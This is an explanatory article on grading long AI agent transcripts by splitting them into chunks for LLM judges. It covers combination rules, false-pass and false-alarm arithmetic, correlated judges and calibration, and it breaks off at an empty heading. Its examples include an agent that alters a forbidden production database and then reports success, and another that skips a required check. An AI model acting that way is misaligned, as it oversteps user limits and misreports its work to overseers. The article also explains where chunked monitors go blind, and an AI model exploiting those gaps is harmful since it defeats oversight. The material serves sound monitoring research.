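# Judging long AI agent transcripts in chunks, in steps and in stages

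## What it means to judge a transcript in pieces

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, opening web pages and editing files, and reading the result of each action before choosing the next. To find out how well an agent did, developers often give the transcript of its work to a language model, called a judge, and ask for a grade. They use the grades to compare agents, choose which runs to train on, and look for misbehaviour in systems already in use.

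An agent transcript can run to hundreds of steps, which may be more than a judge can take in at once. Many methods therefore split the transcript into pieces, have a judge grade each piece, and combine those grades into one for the whole run. Splitting the transcript loses information, and the rule for combining the grades matters because the same piece grades can pass a run under one rule and fail it under another.

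### What the judge reads, and what it has to decide

The full ordered record of an agent's messages, actions and observations on one task is its trajectory. The written form of that record is the transcript. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, writes a trajectory as

$$\tau = (g, s_0, \dots, s_{T-1}, a), \qquad s_t = (h_t, c_t, o_t),$$

where $g$ is the goal, $a$ is the agent's final reply, and each step $s_t$ holds a thought $h_t$, a tool call $c_t$ and the observation $o_t$ that came back. A step, then, is one action or message of the agent together with the observation that follows it. If the user says something in the middle of a run, that counts as an observation too.

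Observations can make a transcript much longer. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) lists the usual causes: wordy web pages, large blocks of structured data, long error reports from crashed programs, and repeated tool responses. Coding agents also start helper agents, each with its own conversation. According to Meridian Labs' *Multi Agent*, a documentation page for the transcript-analysis library Inspect Scout, such a session often totals tens of millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

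The simplest question for a judge is whether the agent succeeded. A typical prompt, from *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for judges, contains the instruction and the trajectory. The judge must be neutral, look for errors and inconsistencies, and give an explanation followed by a single verdict of true or false. Other questions are about conduct. In the worked example in Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner*, the judge answers yes or no to whether the assistant refused a request, and cites the numbered messages it relied on. Whether the agent broke a rule is a question of the same form. A judge can also look for where a run went wrong. This usually means finding the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned a failed trajectory into a success.

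A run can reach its goal and still be bad. Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHorizon*, paired instructions with screen recordings of people doing computer tasks, with a median of 121 steps, and sorted the mismatches by type. One type, the "Bad Side Effect", covers runs that achieve what the user wanted but also bring harm, risk or unwanted consequences. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted a 195-step run of this type that had published unrequested changelog content. In another recording, 115 steps long, the instruction specified a triangle but the recording shows a pentagon. The later recolouring and export matched the instruction, so the run looks finished and correct unless the judge checks the shape.

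The agent's closing message may not show whether it followed procedure. Mohammadi gives the example of a customer-support agent that refunds the correct amount but skips the required eligibility check. Its reply to the customer is the same as if it had done the check, so a judge has to read the middle of the transcript to find the omission.

### Why one call over the whole text can fail

A model can take in only so much text at once, and this limit is its context window. In *TRAIL* (2025), a benchmark of agent transcripts with their errors marked, the longest inputs were about twice the limit of several models under test. Windows have grown since, but so have transcripts. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, gave the same benchmark to three newer models. Between 6% and 8.5% of the research-style runs still overflowed, and between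 22.6% and 29% of the longer software-engineering runs. (They work at Deepchecks, which sells evaluation tools, and their own method judges pieces, so they have a stake in the matter. Overflow is easy to check, though.)

Payload size and image count can be constraints, as well as tokens. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wanted a judge to grade a whole computer-use run in one request, which meant sending up to hundreds of screenshots, or about 500 megabytes. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted such requests. Claude, Gemini and the open models returned errors about payload size, image count or context window.

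When a run is too long for a judge to read, the missing score can have the same effect as a rejection. *SWE-RM* (2025) describes a scoring model for coding agents whose small context window left many long runs without a score. As a result, correct but long solutions dropped out of best-of-N selection, the practice of sampling N answers and keeping the one that a scorer ranks highest.

A transcript can have many steps without having many tokens. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) distinguish a task's horizon, the number of sequential actions it requires, from a model's context length. Three hundred short commands may fit in one model call even when fifteen long web pages do not.

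A judge may read a long transcript badly even if it fits in the context window. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the UK AI Security Institute and other groups, recommends breaking up long transcripts because judges often struggle with them. It cites the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models overlook material far from both ends of their input. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had judges choose the better of two trajectories and report that performance fell sharply on long ones. But long runs tend to come from harder tasks, so it is unclear how much of the fall is due to length.

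*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) sorted long written outputs, rather than agent runs, by length and found that the effect of length on judges depended on the dataset. In one dataset, all four models did better on moderately short outputs than on the shortest or the longest. In another, some models did best on the longer ones. So a designer has to work around the limit when a transcript doesn't fit in the judge's context window, but when it does fit, only a controlled comparison can show whether splitting it helps.

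### The three choices

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, writes a judge with fixed input as $\hat{y} = J(x, C)$, where $x$ is the thing under judgment, $C$ is whatever context comes with it, and $\hat{y}$ is the verdict. If one cuts the transcript into $K$ pieces, this becomes

$$\hat{y}_k = J(x_k, C_k) \quad (k = 1, \dots, K), \qquad \hat{y} = R(\hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_K).$$

Each $\hat{y}_k$ is a local verdict, and $R$ is the combination rule. Specifying a method means stating what the pieces $x_k$ are, what else the judge sees in $C_k$, and how $R$ combines the verdicts.

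Judging work in pieces predates AI agents. Researchers in mathematical reasoning had already graded solutions step by step and trained process reward models, which score each step, whereas outcome models score only the answer. Wang and colleagues name two step-graded mathematics datasets, PRM800K and ProcessBench, as the inspiration for OSWorld-Pro. The approach also comes from long-document summarisation, in which a model summarises each part separately and then summarises the results.

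The smallest piece is usually a single step. A chunk is a run of consecutive steps that the judge reads in one call, and overlapping chunks are often called windows. The CodeArts Model Team (2026), in *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs*, warn that cutting at fixed lengths can separate an action from its observation and so distort the grade. They look for safer places to cut, such as just after an observation.

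Another way to divide a transcript is by subgoal, an intermediate result that the task requires and that a judge can check separately. Tasks in OSWorld-Pro have an average of 9.2 subgoals, and later ones depend on earlier ones. For example, the agent may have to create a spreadsheet, then add totals with formulas, then insert a chart. Unlike the steps in a chunk, the steps that serve one subgoal need not be consecutive.

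How much of a transcript a judge needs to see depends on the question. A tool timeout is visible in a single call, as Dubois and colleagues point out, but detecting an inconsistency requires the whole conversation. When they built a judge to detect refusals, they considered chunking but decided against it because a model may refuse at first and comply later. Madvil and colleagues describe a run in which their single-call judges caught a malformed tool argument that their whole-run judges missed, while only the whole-run judges caught that the agent had retrieved nothing relevant.

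A judge can read a piece of a transcript alone or with the steps that came before it. Showing only the piece takes the least compute. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) gave their step judge the same information that the agent had when it took the step, with no later steps and no verdicts on earlier ones. This suits a judge that has to work while the agent is still running, but it can lead to premature flags. Human annotators, who could read the whole run, marked some of the judge's flags "should not have flagged", including one on a reasonable intermediate step in a coding task.

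One compromise for long runs is a running memory, in which the judge of each chunk receives a summary of the earlier chunks and updates it for the next judge. The CodeArts method works this way. The judge can instead see the whole transcript while grading one piece, which restores the missing context but brings back the problem of length. A tool-using judge is not limited to a fixed $C_k$, because it can search, open and reread parts of the transcript, or check the environment, before it decides.

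**The combination rule.** The common rules are these:

- Minimum: the run gets the score of its worst piece.
- Mean: the run gets the average of the scores of its pieces.
- Product: the run gets the scores of all its pieces multiplied together.
- Last score: the run gets the score of its final piece.
- Any-failure: the run fails if the judge flags any single piece.
- *k* flags needed: the run fails only if the judge flags at least *k* pieces.

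If $R$ is the minimum, mean, product or last score, it may return a number, and someone still has to choose the threshold below which a run fails. $R$ can instead be a judge that reads a chunk note (a short written finding) on each piece and then gives a verdict on the whole transcript.

No rule is right for every purpose. For safety refusals, *Aligning Agents via Planning* bases the label on the worst unsafe episode. This any-failure rule is hard to object to, because nothing else in the run undoes dangerous help the agent has already given. Madvil and colleagues also use any-failure by default, but they concede that one formatting slip in a long run should not count against the run if it doesn't affect the reasoning.

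A judging procedure can give a false pass, accepting a bad trajectory, or a false alarm, rejecting a good trajectory or a clean piece of one. A single accuracy figure can hide which error a judge tends to make. On the harder part of AgentHorizon, Lù and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.6 27B, each reading whole recordings in one call, had almost the same balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on good runs and accuracy on bad ones), at 77.4% and 77.6%. But Gemini rejected 30% of the good runs and accepted 15.3% of the bad ones, while Qwen rejected 6.2% of the good runs and accepted 38.5% of the bad ones. Using them to filter runs for training would therefore produce quite different datasets.

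### A 60-step example

In an invented example, a company asks an agent to fix a fault in its billing software, and the agent takes 60 steps. If we cut the transcript into three chunks of 20 steps each, the important events fall as follows.

| Step | What happens | Chunk |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The user forbids changes to the production database, the live one that holds customers' records | 1 (steps 1–20) |
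| 21 | An edit by the agent breaks a test | 2 (steps 21–40) |
| 24 | The agent notices and repairs it | 2 (steps 21–40) |
| 47 | The agent runs a harmless-looking script, which alters the production database | 3 (steps 41–60) |
| 60 | The agent reports success | 3 (steps 41–60) |

The run goes wrong at step 47, but seeing this requires reading both step 47 and step 4, and no chunk contains both. Facts that matter only when someone reads distant parts of a transcript together are called cross-chunk information. Chunk 1 has the rule but no violation, and chunk 2 contains a mistake and its repair, so both pass. Chunk 3 has a script that writes to a database, which is ordinary work for a coding agent. Nothing in that chunk forbids it, so a judge that reads only chunk 3 has no grounds for a flag, however capable it is. Since all three chunks pass, every choice of $R$ on the list passes the run,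 and no other choice could catch the violation because the local verdicts contain no trace of it.

Now suppose the judge sees the same run one step at a time, again with no context. Step 21 is a recovered mistake, an error that the agent later notices and fixes, but it looks like a failure because the repair is three steps away. If the judge flags only that step, any-failure fails the run, which is the correct verdict for the wrong reason. If the script at step 47 had touched only a test copy of the database, the run would be good, but the flag at step 21 would still be there and any-failure would produce a false alarm. Requiring two flags would pass both the good and bad versions. Using the last score would also pass both, because it depends only on the positive report at step 60.

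Giving the step judge more context fixes only some of its errors. If it sees everything that came before, it can catch the violation at step 47 because the prohibition is in view. It will still misjudge step 21, because what redeems that step comes later. A running memory could carry the prohibition from chunk 1 to chunk 3 if the prohibition survives two rounds of summarising. Whoever writes the summary at step 20 has to keep one sentence from step 4 without knowing that it will matter later.

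## Theory: how combination rules change false passes and false alarms

The billing example showed how several combination rules can go wrong on a single run. How often they go wrong over many runs depends mainly on $d$, the chance that the judge flags a piece containing an error, and $f$, the chance that it flags a clean piece. Suppose at first that a transcript has $n$ pieces, a bad run has its error in exactly one of them, and the judge's flags are independent.

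### When one flag fails the run

Under the any-failure rule, a good run passes only if the judge leaves all $n$ clean pieces unflagged, which happens with probability $(1-f)^n$. So the false-alarm rate is

$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

A bad run passes only if the judge misses the error and also flags none of the other $n-1$ pieces. So the false-pass rate is

$$(1-d)(1-f)^{n-1}.$$

With $n=50$, $d=0.8$ and $f=0.02$, the judge catches four errors in five and wrongly flags one clean piece in fifty. A good run gives it fifty chances to make that mistake, so the false-alarm rate is $1-0.98^{50}$, or 64%. The false-pass rate is $0.2 \times 0.98^{49}$, or 7.4%.

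The 7.4% false-pass rate is lower than the 20% of errors the judge misses when it reads the piece that contains them, but splitting the transcript hasn't made the judge better at detection. It still flags the faulty piece in 80% of bad runs. In another 12.6%, it misses the fault but flags a clean piece, so the run fails anyway. These runs count as catches if only the verdicts are counted, but anyone who uses their flags to find out what went wrong will look in the wrong place.

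A fairer measure is the share of bad runs that the procedure rejects minus the share of good runs that it rejects. For any-failure this difference is

$$(d-f)(1-f)^{n-1},$$

which is 0.78 for a single piece and 0.29 for fifty. Statisticians call it Youden's J. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven open-weight models to check answers, ten times per answer, in 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset. The size of this gap predicted almost perfectly how well the repeated verdicts could separate right answers from wrong ones (the rank correlation was 0.96). When the gap was below about 0.2, the verdicts separated them poorly.

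To get the false-alarm rate down to 5% with fifty pieces, $f$ has to be about 0.1%, a twentieth of what it was. If $d$ stays at 0.8, the false-pass rate then rises to 19%, because a stray flag now rarely fails a bad run whose real error was missed. In practice $d$ would probably drop too, since a judge that flags less will usually flag fewer real errors.

The formula assumes that stray flags on different pieces of a run are independent. They may not be, because a judge may dislike one agent's style, or one kind of task, and raise most of its stray flags on the same few runs. If the stray-flag rate varies across runs according to a beta distribution, the average can stay at 2% while flags on two clean pieces of the same run have a correlation of 0.1. In that case, the false-alarm rate falls from 64% to about 29%, and the false-pass rate rises from 7.4% to about 14%. A team that measures $f$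 on separate pieces and puts it into the formula may therefore badly misjudge its false-alarm rate for whole runs.

### Requiring more flags

Failing a run only when the judge flags at least two pieces lowers the false-alarm rate from 64% to 26% with the same judge. But it raises the false-pass rate to 45%, because most bad runs contain only one real error, and catching that error no longer fails the run unless the judge also flags another piece by mistake. The table gives the rates for fifty pieces. Its last column covers errors that no single piece reveals, which the next subsection discusses.

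| Rule | Good runs rejected | Bad runs accepted, error visible in one piece | Bad runs accepted, error visible in no single piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-failure, $f=2\%$ | 64% | 7.4% | 36% |
| Two flags needed, $f=2\%$ | 26% | 45% | 74% |
| Three flags needed, $f=2\%$ | 7.8% | 78% | 92% |
| Any-failure, $f=0.1\%$ | 4.9% | 19% | 95% |

If the judge can be made more specific without losing much detection, doing so is a far better way to cut false alarms than requiring more flags to fail a run. Counting flags makes more sense when bad runs tend to go wrong in many places.

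The right rule also depends on what the verdicts are for. Say a team wants clean training data and has 1,000 runs, of which 100 are bad. Any-failure keeps about 335 runs, of which about 7 (2.2%) are bad. Requiring two flags keeps about 707, of which 45 (6.3%) are bad. If the team can easily generate more runs, it may accept losing 572 good ones (64%) for a cleaner set, although any-failure will discard long runs far more often than short ones. That false-alarm rate would make any-failure useless for reporting how often an agent succeeds.

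### Rules that combine scores

A judge can give each piece a score instead of a flag, for example from 0 (certainly wrong) to 1 (certainly fine). The minimum rule, which compares the lowest score to a threshold, is then equivalent to the any-failure rule, because the lowest score is below the threshold exactly when at least one score is. The formulas above still apply, with $f$ as the chance that a clean piece scores below the threshold.

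Taking the minimum of the piece scores makes the verdict depend on the single noisiest one. Suppose clean pieces score 0.8 on average, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.1. The expected minimum for a flawless run is about 0.68 with five pieces, 0.58 with fifty and 0.53 with two hundred. A fixed threshold of 0.6 would therefore pass the typical short run and fail the typical long one, though both are flawless.

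Both rules rest on an assumption that Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) state for mathematical reasoning in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*: a chain of steps is correct if and only if every step is correct. They label each prefix (the question and all the steps so far) by whether it contains an error. Once a prefix contains an error, every longer prefix does too, so the label of the whole chain is the maximum of the prefix labels. Their main analysis leaves out self-correction, which is a serious omission for agents because a run can still be good if the agent recovers from a mistake.

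The mean has the opposite weakness, because it can hide a single bad piece. Forty-nine perfect scores and one zero average 0.98, while a good run averages only 0.97 if a slightly strict judge gives every piece that score. One bad piece lowers the mean by at most $1/n$, while independent noise in the mean shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$. If the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.1, one zero shifts the mean of five pieces by about 4.5 standard deviations, the mean of fifty by 1.4, and the mean of two hundred by 0.7. The mean is a reasonable rule when quality problems are spread across the run, as when an agent makes small mistakes throughout, but it is close to useless for detecting one fatal act in a long run.

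Multiplying the scores makes a single zero decisive, but the result also falls with length. Fifty scores of 0.98 multiply to 0.36. That is the chance of no stray flag in fifty pieces, and the product rule is in effect asking for the chance that every piece is fine, assuming independence. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, use the same rule with risk scores $s_j$, where a higher number is worse:

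$$S = 1-\prod_{j=1}^{n}(1-s_j), \qquad \max_j s_j \;\le\; S \;\le\; \sum_j s_j.$$

The bounds show how much the total can depend on small risks. Fifty steps with a risk of 0.02 each give a total of 0.64, while one step with a risk of 0.5 and forty-nine with a risk of 0 give 0.5. The rule therefore ranks the run with no high-risk step as the riskier one. That ranking is correct if each 0.02 is a real, independent 2% chance of failure, but wrong if the judge simply gives 0.02 to any step where it sees no problem.

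Jia and colleagues use a compromise between the maximum and the mean. If $p_t$ is the error probability at position $t$, their rule takes a weighted average in which larger probabilities get larger weights:

$$\sum_t w_t p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}.$$

A small temperature $\alpha$ brings the result close to the maximum, and a large one brings it close to the mean. If one piece in fifty has $p=1$ and the rest have $p=0$, the combined score is 0.05 at $\alpha=1$, 0.75 at $\alpha=0.2$ and 0.998 at $\alpha=0.1$. This doesn't escape the length problem, though. At $\alpha=0.2$ the same single error gives only 0.43 among two hundred pieces. (They designed the rule for training a process reward model; a later section covers measured comparisons of combination rules.)

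If the rule uses only the last score, its error rates don't depend on $n$. When the judge sees only the final piece, it catches an error elsewhere only by wrongly flagging that piece, so the rule passes 98% of such runs when $f=0.02$. The rule is worth considering only when the judge of the final piece also sees, or remembers, what came before.

### Errors that no single piece shows

The calculations so far assumed that one piece contains the evidence of the error. For a cross-chunk error like the one in the billing example, no piece does, so $d$ falls to $f$. The false-pass rate becomes

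$$(1-f)(1-f)^{n-1} = (1-f)^n,$$

which is one minus the false-alarm rate. Any-failure then rejects 64% of the bad runs and 64% of the good ones. Youden's J is zero, and a biased coin would do as well.

Improving the judge in the usual sense increases the false-pass rate on these runs. Cutting $f$ from 2% to 0.1% raises it from 36% to 95%, because most of the stray flags that failed these runs are gone. Those flags had nothing to do with the error, so losing them does no harm. But a team that tests its pipeline only on bad runs of this kind could see false passes rise sharply after a real improvement to the judge and wrongly conclude that the judge got worse.

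Most collections of bad runs will contain both kinds of error. Suppose the evidence fits in one piece for 80% of bad runs and spans several pieces for the other 20%. With fifty pieces, $d=0.8$ and $f=0.1\%$, the overall false-pass rate is $0.8 \times 19\% + 0.2 \times 95\%$, or about 34%. Even a judge that caught every error visible in a single piece would still have a false-pass rate of 19%. Lowering the rate further requires changing what the judge reads, such as by using larger pieces or including some memory of earlier ones.

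### Several looks at the same error

When a judge reads a transcript in fifty separate chunks, it sees a given error only once. A designer can have it check the same steps more than once, by calling it repeatedly on one chunk or by overlapping the windows so that each step falls in two of them. If the misses are independent, their probabilities multiply, so a judge that misses an error 20% of the time will miss it on both of two checks $0.2^2$, or 4%, of the time.

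Independent misses are a lot to ask for. Some errors are obvious and some are subtle, and a judge that overlooks a subtle one will probably overlook it again. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two looks and $m$ is the average miss rate, the chance that both looks miss is

$$m^2+\rho\,m(1-m).$$

With $m=0.2$, this is 4% at $\rho=0$, 12% at $\rho=0.5$ and 20% at $\rho=1$, where the second look adds nothing.

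Zhang and Martinez measured the correlation between repeated calls to the same judge, at a temperature of 0.7, which leaves some randomness in the output. On a dataset with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, it lay between 0.50 and 0.93. They convert this into an effective number of independent ratings,

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho},$$

and find that ten calls were worth between 1.07 and 1.81. No number of further calls can push this above $1/\rho$. Their judges had between 1 and 32 billion parameters and were checking short answers rather than agent transcripts, so the exact values may not carry over.

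The effective number describes how precisely an average of the votes measures something, so it can't be used as the exponent in $0.2^N$ to find the chance that every call misses. Calculating that chance requires a model of how the miss rate varies. The beta-binomial model, which Zhang and Martinez also use, is convenient. With an average miss rate of 20% and $\rho=0.5$, the chance that every call misses is 12% for two calls, 5.9% for five and 3.4% for ten. If the calls were independent, the chance for ten would be one in ten million. It takes about eight of these correlated calls to reach the 4% that two independent calls would give.

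The extra looks also cause more false alarms. Doubling fifty windows to a hundred, with $f$ still at 2%, raises the false-alarm rate under any-failure from 64% to 87% if all stray flags are independent. If the two looks at each place have a correlation of 0.5 on clean material too, the rate rises to about 78%. The same doubling raises detection of the actual error from 80% to 96% in the independent case and to 88% in the correlated one.

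A designer could instead use the second look for confirmation, failing the run only if both looks flag the same place. Two flags in different places would not be enough. If the looks are independent, this rule would cut false alarms to 2% while still detecting 64% of visible errors. At $\rho=0.5$, false alarms would be about 40% and detection 72%. Confirmation therefore works well when false flags are random, but much less well when the judge consistently flags something harmless.

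Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) study a related trade-off in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. In their setup, a person questions a language model about a claim and rejects the claim at the first failed check. Each added check is another chance to catch a false claim, but also another chance to reject a true one. They bound both error rates using products with one factor per check, then look for the review lengths at which both bounds meet their targets. In one example, reviews of 2 to 11 checks keep false acceptance below 10% and false rejection below 20%.

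The same reasoning gives a range for the number of looks at one passage. With $d=0.8$, $f=0.02$ and independent verdicts, it takes at least two looks to keep false passes within 5%, and at most five to keep false alarms within 10%. Zhang and colleagues' products don't require independence, but each factor must hold whatever happened in the earlier checks. Shared blind spots violate this condition. At $\rho=0.5$, a judge that misses 20% of errors on its first look misses 60% of those same errors on its second.

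### What correlation does to a long series of checks

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out what happens as the number of such checks grows. In a verifier cascade, a system returns an answer only if $k$ verifier calls all accept it, which is the any-failure rule applied to repeated looks at one thing. Let $p_0$ be the share of answers that are correct to begin with, and let $\alpha$ be the chance that the verifier accepts a particular wrong answer. In the simplest version of the model the verifier never rejects a correct answer. The share of correct answers among those that survive $k$ checks is then

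$$r_k=\frac{p_0}{p_0+(1-p_0)\,m_k}, \qquad m_k=\mathbb{E}[\alpha^k],$$

where the average runs over the wrong answers.

If $\alpha$ is the same for every wrong answer, $m_k=\alpha^k$ and the failure rate $1-r_k$ shrinks exponentially. If $\alpha$ varies among wrong answers, the early checks remove the errors that are easy to catch, and the errors left for later checks are the ones the verifier tends to accept. When $\alpha$ follows a beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$, the failure rate shrinks only polynomially, in proportion to $k^{-b}$. In Han's example, half the answers are wrong at the start, the verifier accepts wrong answers 30% of the time on average, and the correlation between checks is 0.3. After ten checks, the independence formula gives a failure rate of 0.0006%, while the correlated model gives 1.8%, about 3,000 times as high.

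There can also be a ceiling. If the verifier never catches some share $u$ of the wrong answers, then $m_k$ cannot fall below $u$, and $r_k$ cannot rise above

$$\frac{p_0}{p_0+(1-p_0)\,u}.$$

With half the answers wrong and $u=0.1$, reliability stops at 91% however many checks the system runs.

Once the verifier also rejects some correct answers, more checks can do harm. In another of Han's examples, it accepts 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones on average, so each check looks worthwhile. The share of correct answers among those that pass every check starts at 50%, peaks at 79% after five checks, and falls to 62% after twenty. In this example, fewer correct answers than wrong ones are nearly certain to pass each check, so a long series of checks eliminates the correct ones faster. This result follows mathematically from the assumptions, but Han tests the estimation methods only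 on simulated data, and whether real judges behave like this is an open question.

The main assumption is that, for a given answer, every check has the same chance $\alpha$ of accepting it and the checks are otherwise independent. In a chunked transcript, repeated calls on one chunk fit this assumption well, and overlapping windows that all contain the full evidence of an error fit it roughly. The fit is worse when one window contains the cause of an error and its neighbour contains only the effect, because each window then has its own detection rate.

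The model doesn't fit chunks from different parts of the transcript. In the running example, forty-nine of the fifty chunks contain no evidence of the error, but setting $k=50$ would count each of them as another chance to catch it. The independence formula would then give a false-pass rate of $0.2^{50}$. The judge actually misses the error 20% of the time, and the false-pass rate is lower than that only because the judge sometimes flags other chunks by mistake.

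Wrong rejections also matter more when the set of runs is fixed. Han's $r_k$ describes the answers that survive, which is the right quantity if the system can generate another answer whenever the verifier rejects one. Someone grading a fixed set of runs has to count each wrongly rejected run as a mistake.

Han's ceiling does apply to cross-chunk errors. A judge that never sees the two relevant passages together accepts a run with such an error at the same rate as a good run, on every call. If half of all runs are bad and a fifth of the bad ones have errors of this kind, then at most 83% of the runs a judge accepts will be good, even if it makes no other mistakes. Han's main advice for correlated checks is to use a different model family or another source of evidence, but a different model won't help here if it reads the same chunks.

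### Using different judges

Measurements so far suggest that different models share many blind spots, so a second model may add little even when an error is visible in the chunk. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. By the formula for $N_{\text{eff}}$, the panel was worth 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above about 2.6. Kohli took the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct and chose many questions on which they disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But item difficulty, measured by how much the humans disagreed, accounted for only a small part of the shortfall.

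More accurate judges don't seem to be more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independence predicts. The formula for joint misses gives about the same ratio, since two judges with an error rate of 8% and $\rho=0.56$ err together 4.8% of the time, compared with 0.64% if their errors were independent.

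Judges' errors may overlap even more where a judge is confidently wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took the 84 cases on which a decision model, a different kind of judge, was most confident in a wrong answer. The language models gave the same wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts, against about 50% expected. Because these cases were picked for confidence, the 96% figure describes the worst part of the overlap, not the average.

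Hossain and colleagues found more independence when they mixed strong and weak judges. Adding five small open-weight models to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for the three frontier models from different companies. Under the any-failure rule, adding a weak judge would be even worse, because any one of its false alarms could fail a run. Diversity helps only if the new judge is also accurate enough, and its accuracy has to be measured on long transcripts.

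### Setting thresholds by length

Since false alarms under any-failure grow with the number of pieces, a threshold that works for short runs will not work for long ones. The table uses the same judge as before ($d=0.8$, $f=0.02$) and again assumes independent flags. The last column gives the stray-flag rate, $1-0.95^{1/n}$, that would keep false alarms at 5%.

| Pieces | False alarms | False passes | Stray-flag rate needed for 5% false alarms |
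|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 18% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 18% | 17% | 0.51% |
| 20 | 33% | 14% | 0.26% |
| 50 | 64% | 7.4% | 0.10% |
| 100 | 87% | 2.7% | 0.05% |
| 200 | 98% | 0.4% | 0.03% |

A stricter score threshold for each length could bring the judge's stray-flag rate to the value in the last column. But showing with 95% confidence that $f$ is at most 0.1% requires about 3,000 clean pieces with no flags. Even then, the false-alarm rate for whole runs could differ from 5%, because flags within a run may be correlated.

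It is safer to calibrate on whole runs. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, collect runs known to be good, record the worst score in each, and set the threshold so that few of those worst scores fall beyond it. Steps within a run can depend on one another in any way, because each run contributes only one number. To guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$ with confidence $1-\delta$, the method needs at least

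$$n_{\text{good}} \ge \frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

good runs. (Here $\alpha$ is the target false-alarm rate, not Han's acceptance rate.) For 5% false alarms at 95% confidence that is 59 runs, and for 1% it is 299. Fifty-nine runs of fifty pieces contain about 3,000 pieces, so the labelling bill is about the same as for calibrating on pieces, without the assumption of independence.

With only 59 good runs, the bare minimum, the threshold has to sit at the worst score in the set, and one odd run can make the judge so lenient that it catches little. With 300 good runs, the procedure can leave eight of them beyond the threshold. Sadhuka and colleagues found that a few hundred calibration runs, good and bad together, were enough in practice.

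Calibrating the judge's probabilities doesn't have the same effect, even if they are perfectly accurate. In a toy example, Sadhuka and colleagues suppose that a judge correctly gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the remaining 1% a 50% chance. The first group then contains about half of all successful runs, and a rule that rejects every run with a chance below 1% would reject them all. Checking such probabilities after every step adds a second problem, because each check is another chance to reject a good run.

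Limiting false alarms also doesn't limit how many bad runs get through. On HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, with a lax limit of 40% false alarms, a threshold on the worst raw score rejected only 12% of good runs but caught just 36% of bad ones. Sadhuka and colleagues caught 78% of bad runs, while rejecting 31% of good ones, with a statistic that compares how likely the whole sequence of scores so far would be in a failed run and in a successful one. Learning from the pattern of scores can therefore catch more bad runs than relying on the single worst score.

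A threshold calibrated this way meets the target false alarm rate for the mix of lengths in the calibration set, but not for each length separately. Suppose half of the good runs have 10 pieces and half have 100, and the threshold keeps false alarms at 5% overall. If pieces are flagged independently, the judge would reject about 1% of the short good runs and 9% of the long ones. If the agent later takes on longer tasks, the overall rate will rise above 5%.

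One simple fix is to group runs into bands by number of pieces and calibrate each band separately, with at least 59 good runs in each. Bands of longer runs will probably need the most labeling, since long runs often come from hard tasks. If only a fifth of the runs in a band succeed, someone must label about 300 to find 59 good ones. Where that is too many, evaluators could pool data across bands by modeling how the worst score changes with length, but the calibration would then depend on the model being accurate.

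Opoku and Banahene also calibrate on whole runs, but they limit the share of all runs that are both bad and accepted. They choose the most lenient threshold at which (accepted bad runs + 1) / (total runs + 1), counted on the calibration set, is at most the target. A 5% target requires at least 19 calibration runs. With 19, none of the accepted runs can be bad, and with 199, up to nine can be. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, and it is weak when failures are rare. If only 4% of runs are bad, accepting every run already meets a 5% target.

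Limiting the false-pass rate itself requires bad runs. Sadhuka and colleagues note that their method also works with good and bad runs swapped, and by the same formula a 10% false-pass rate at 95% confidence needs at least 29 bad runs. These have to come from the agent that the judge will grade. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, had GPT-4o mini check school-level mathematics answers from models of different sizes. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from a model with 14 billion, presumably because the larger model's mistakes were subtler. So a threshold calibrated on an old agent's failures can let through many more of a new agent's. Calibrating on errors planted by hand carries a similar risk, since they are often visible in one place and would make $d$ look higher than it is on errors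 spread across chunks.

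## Experiments on combining step scores in mathematics

Researchers have tested combination rules mostly in mathematics, where final answers are easy to check. In a typical experiment, a language model (the solver) writes several solutions to one problem, and a process reward model scores every step. A combination rule turns the step scores into one score per solution, and the experimenter checks whether the top-scoring solution has the right answer. If the rules are compared on the same solutions and step scores, any difference in accuracy comes from the rules.

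### Early comparisons

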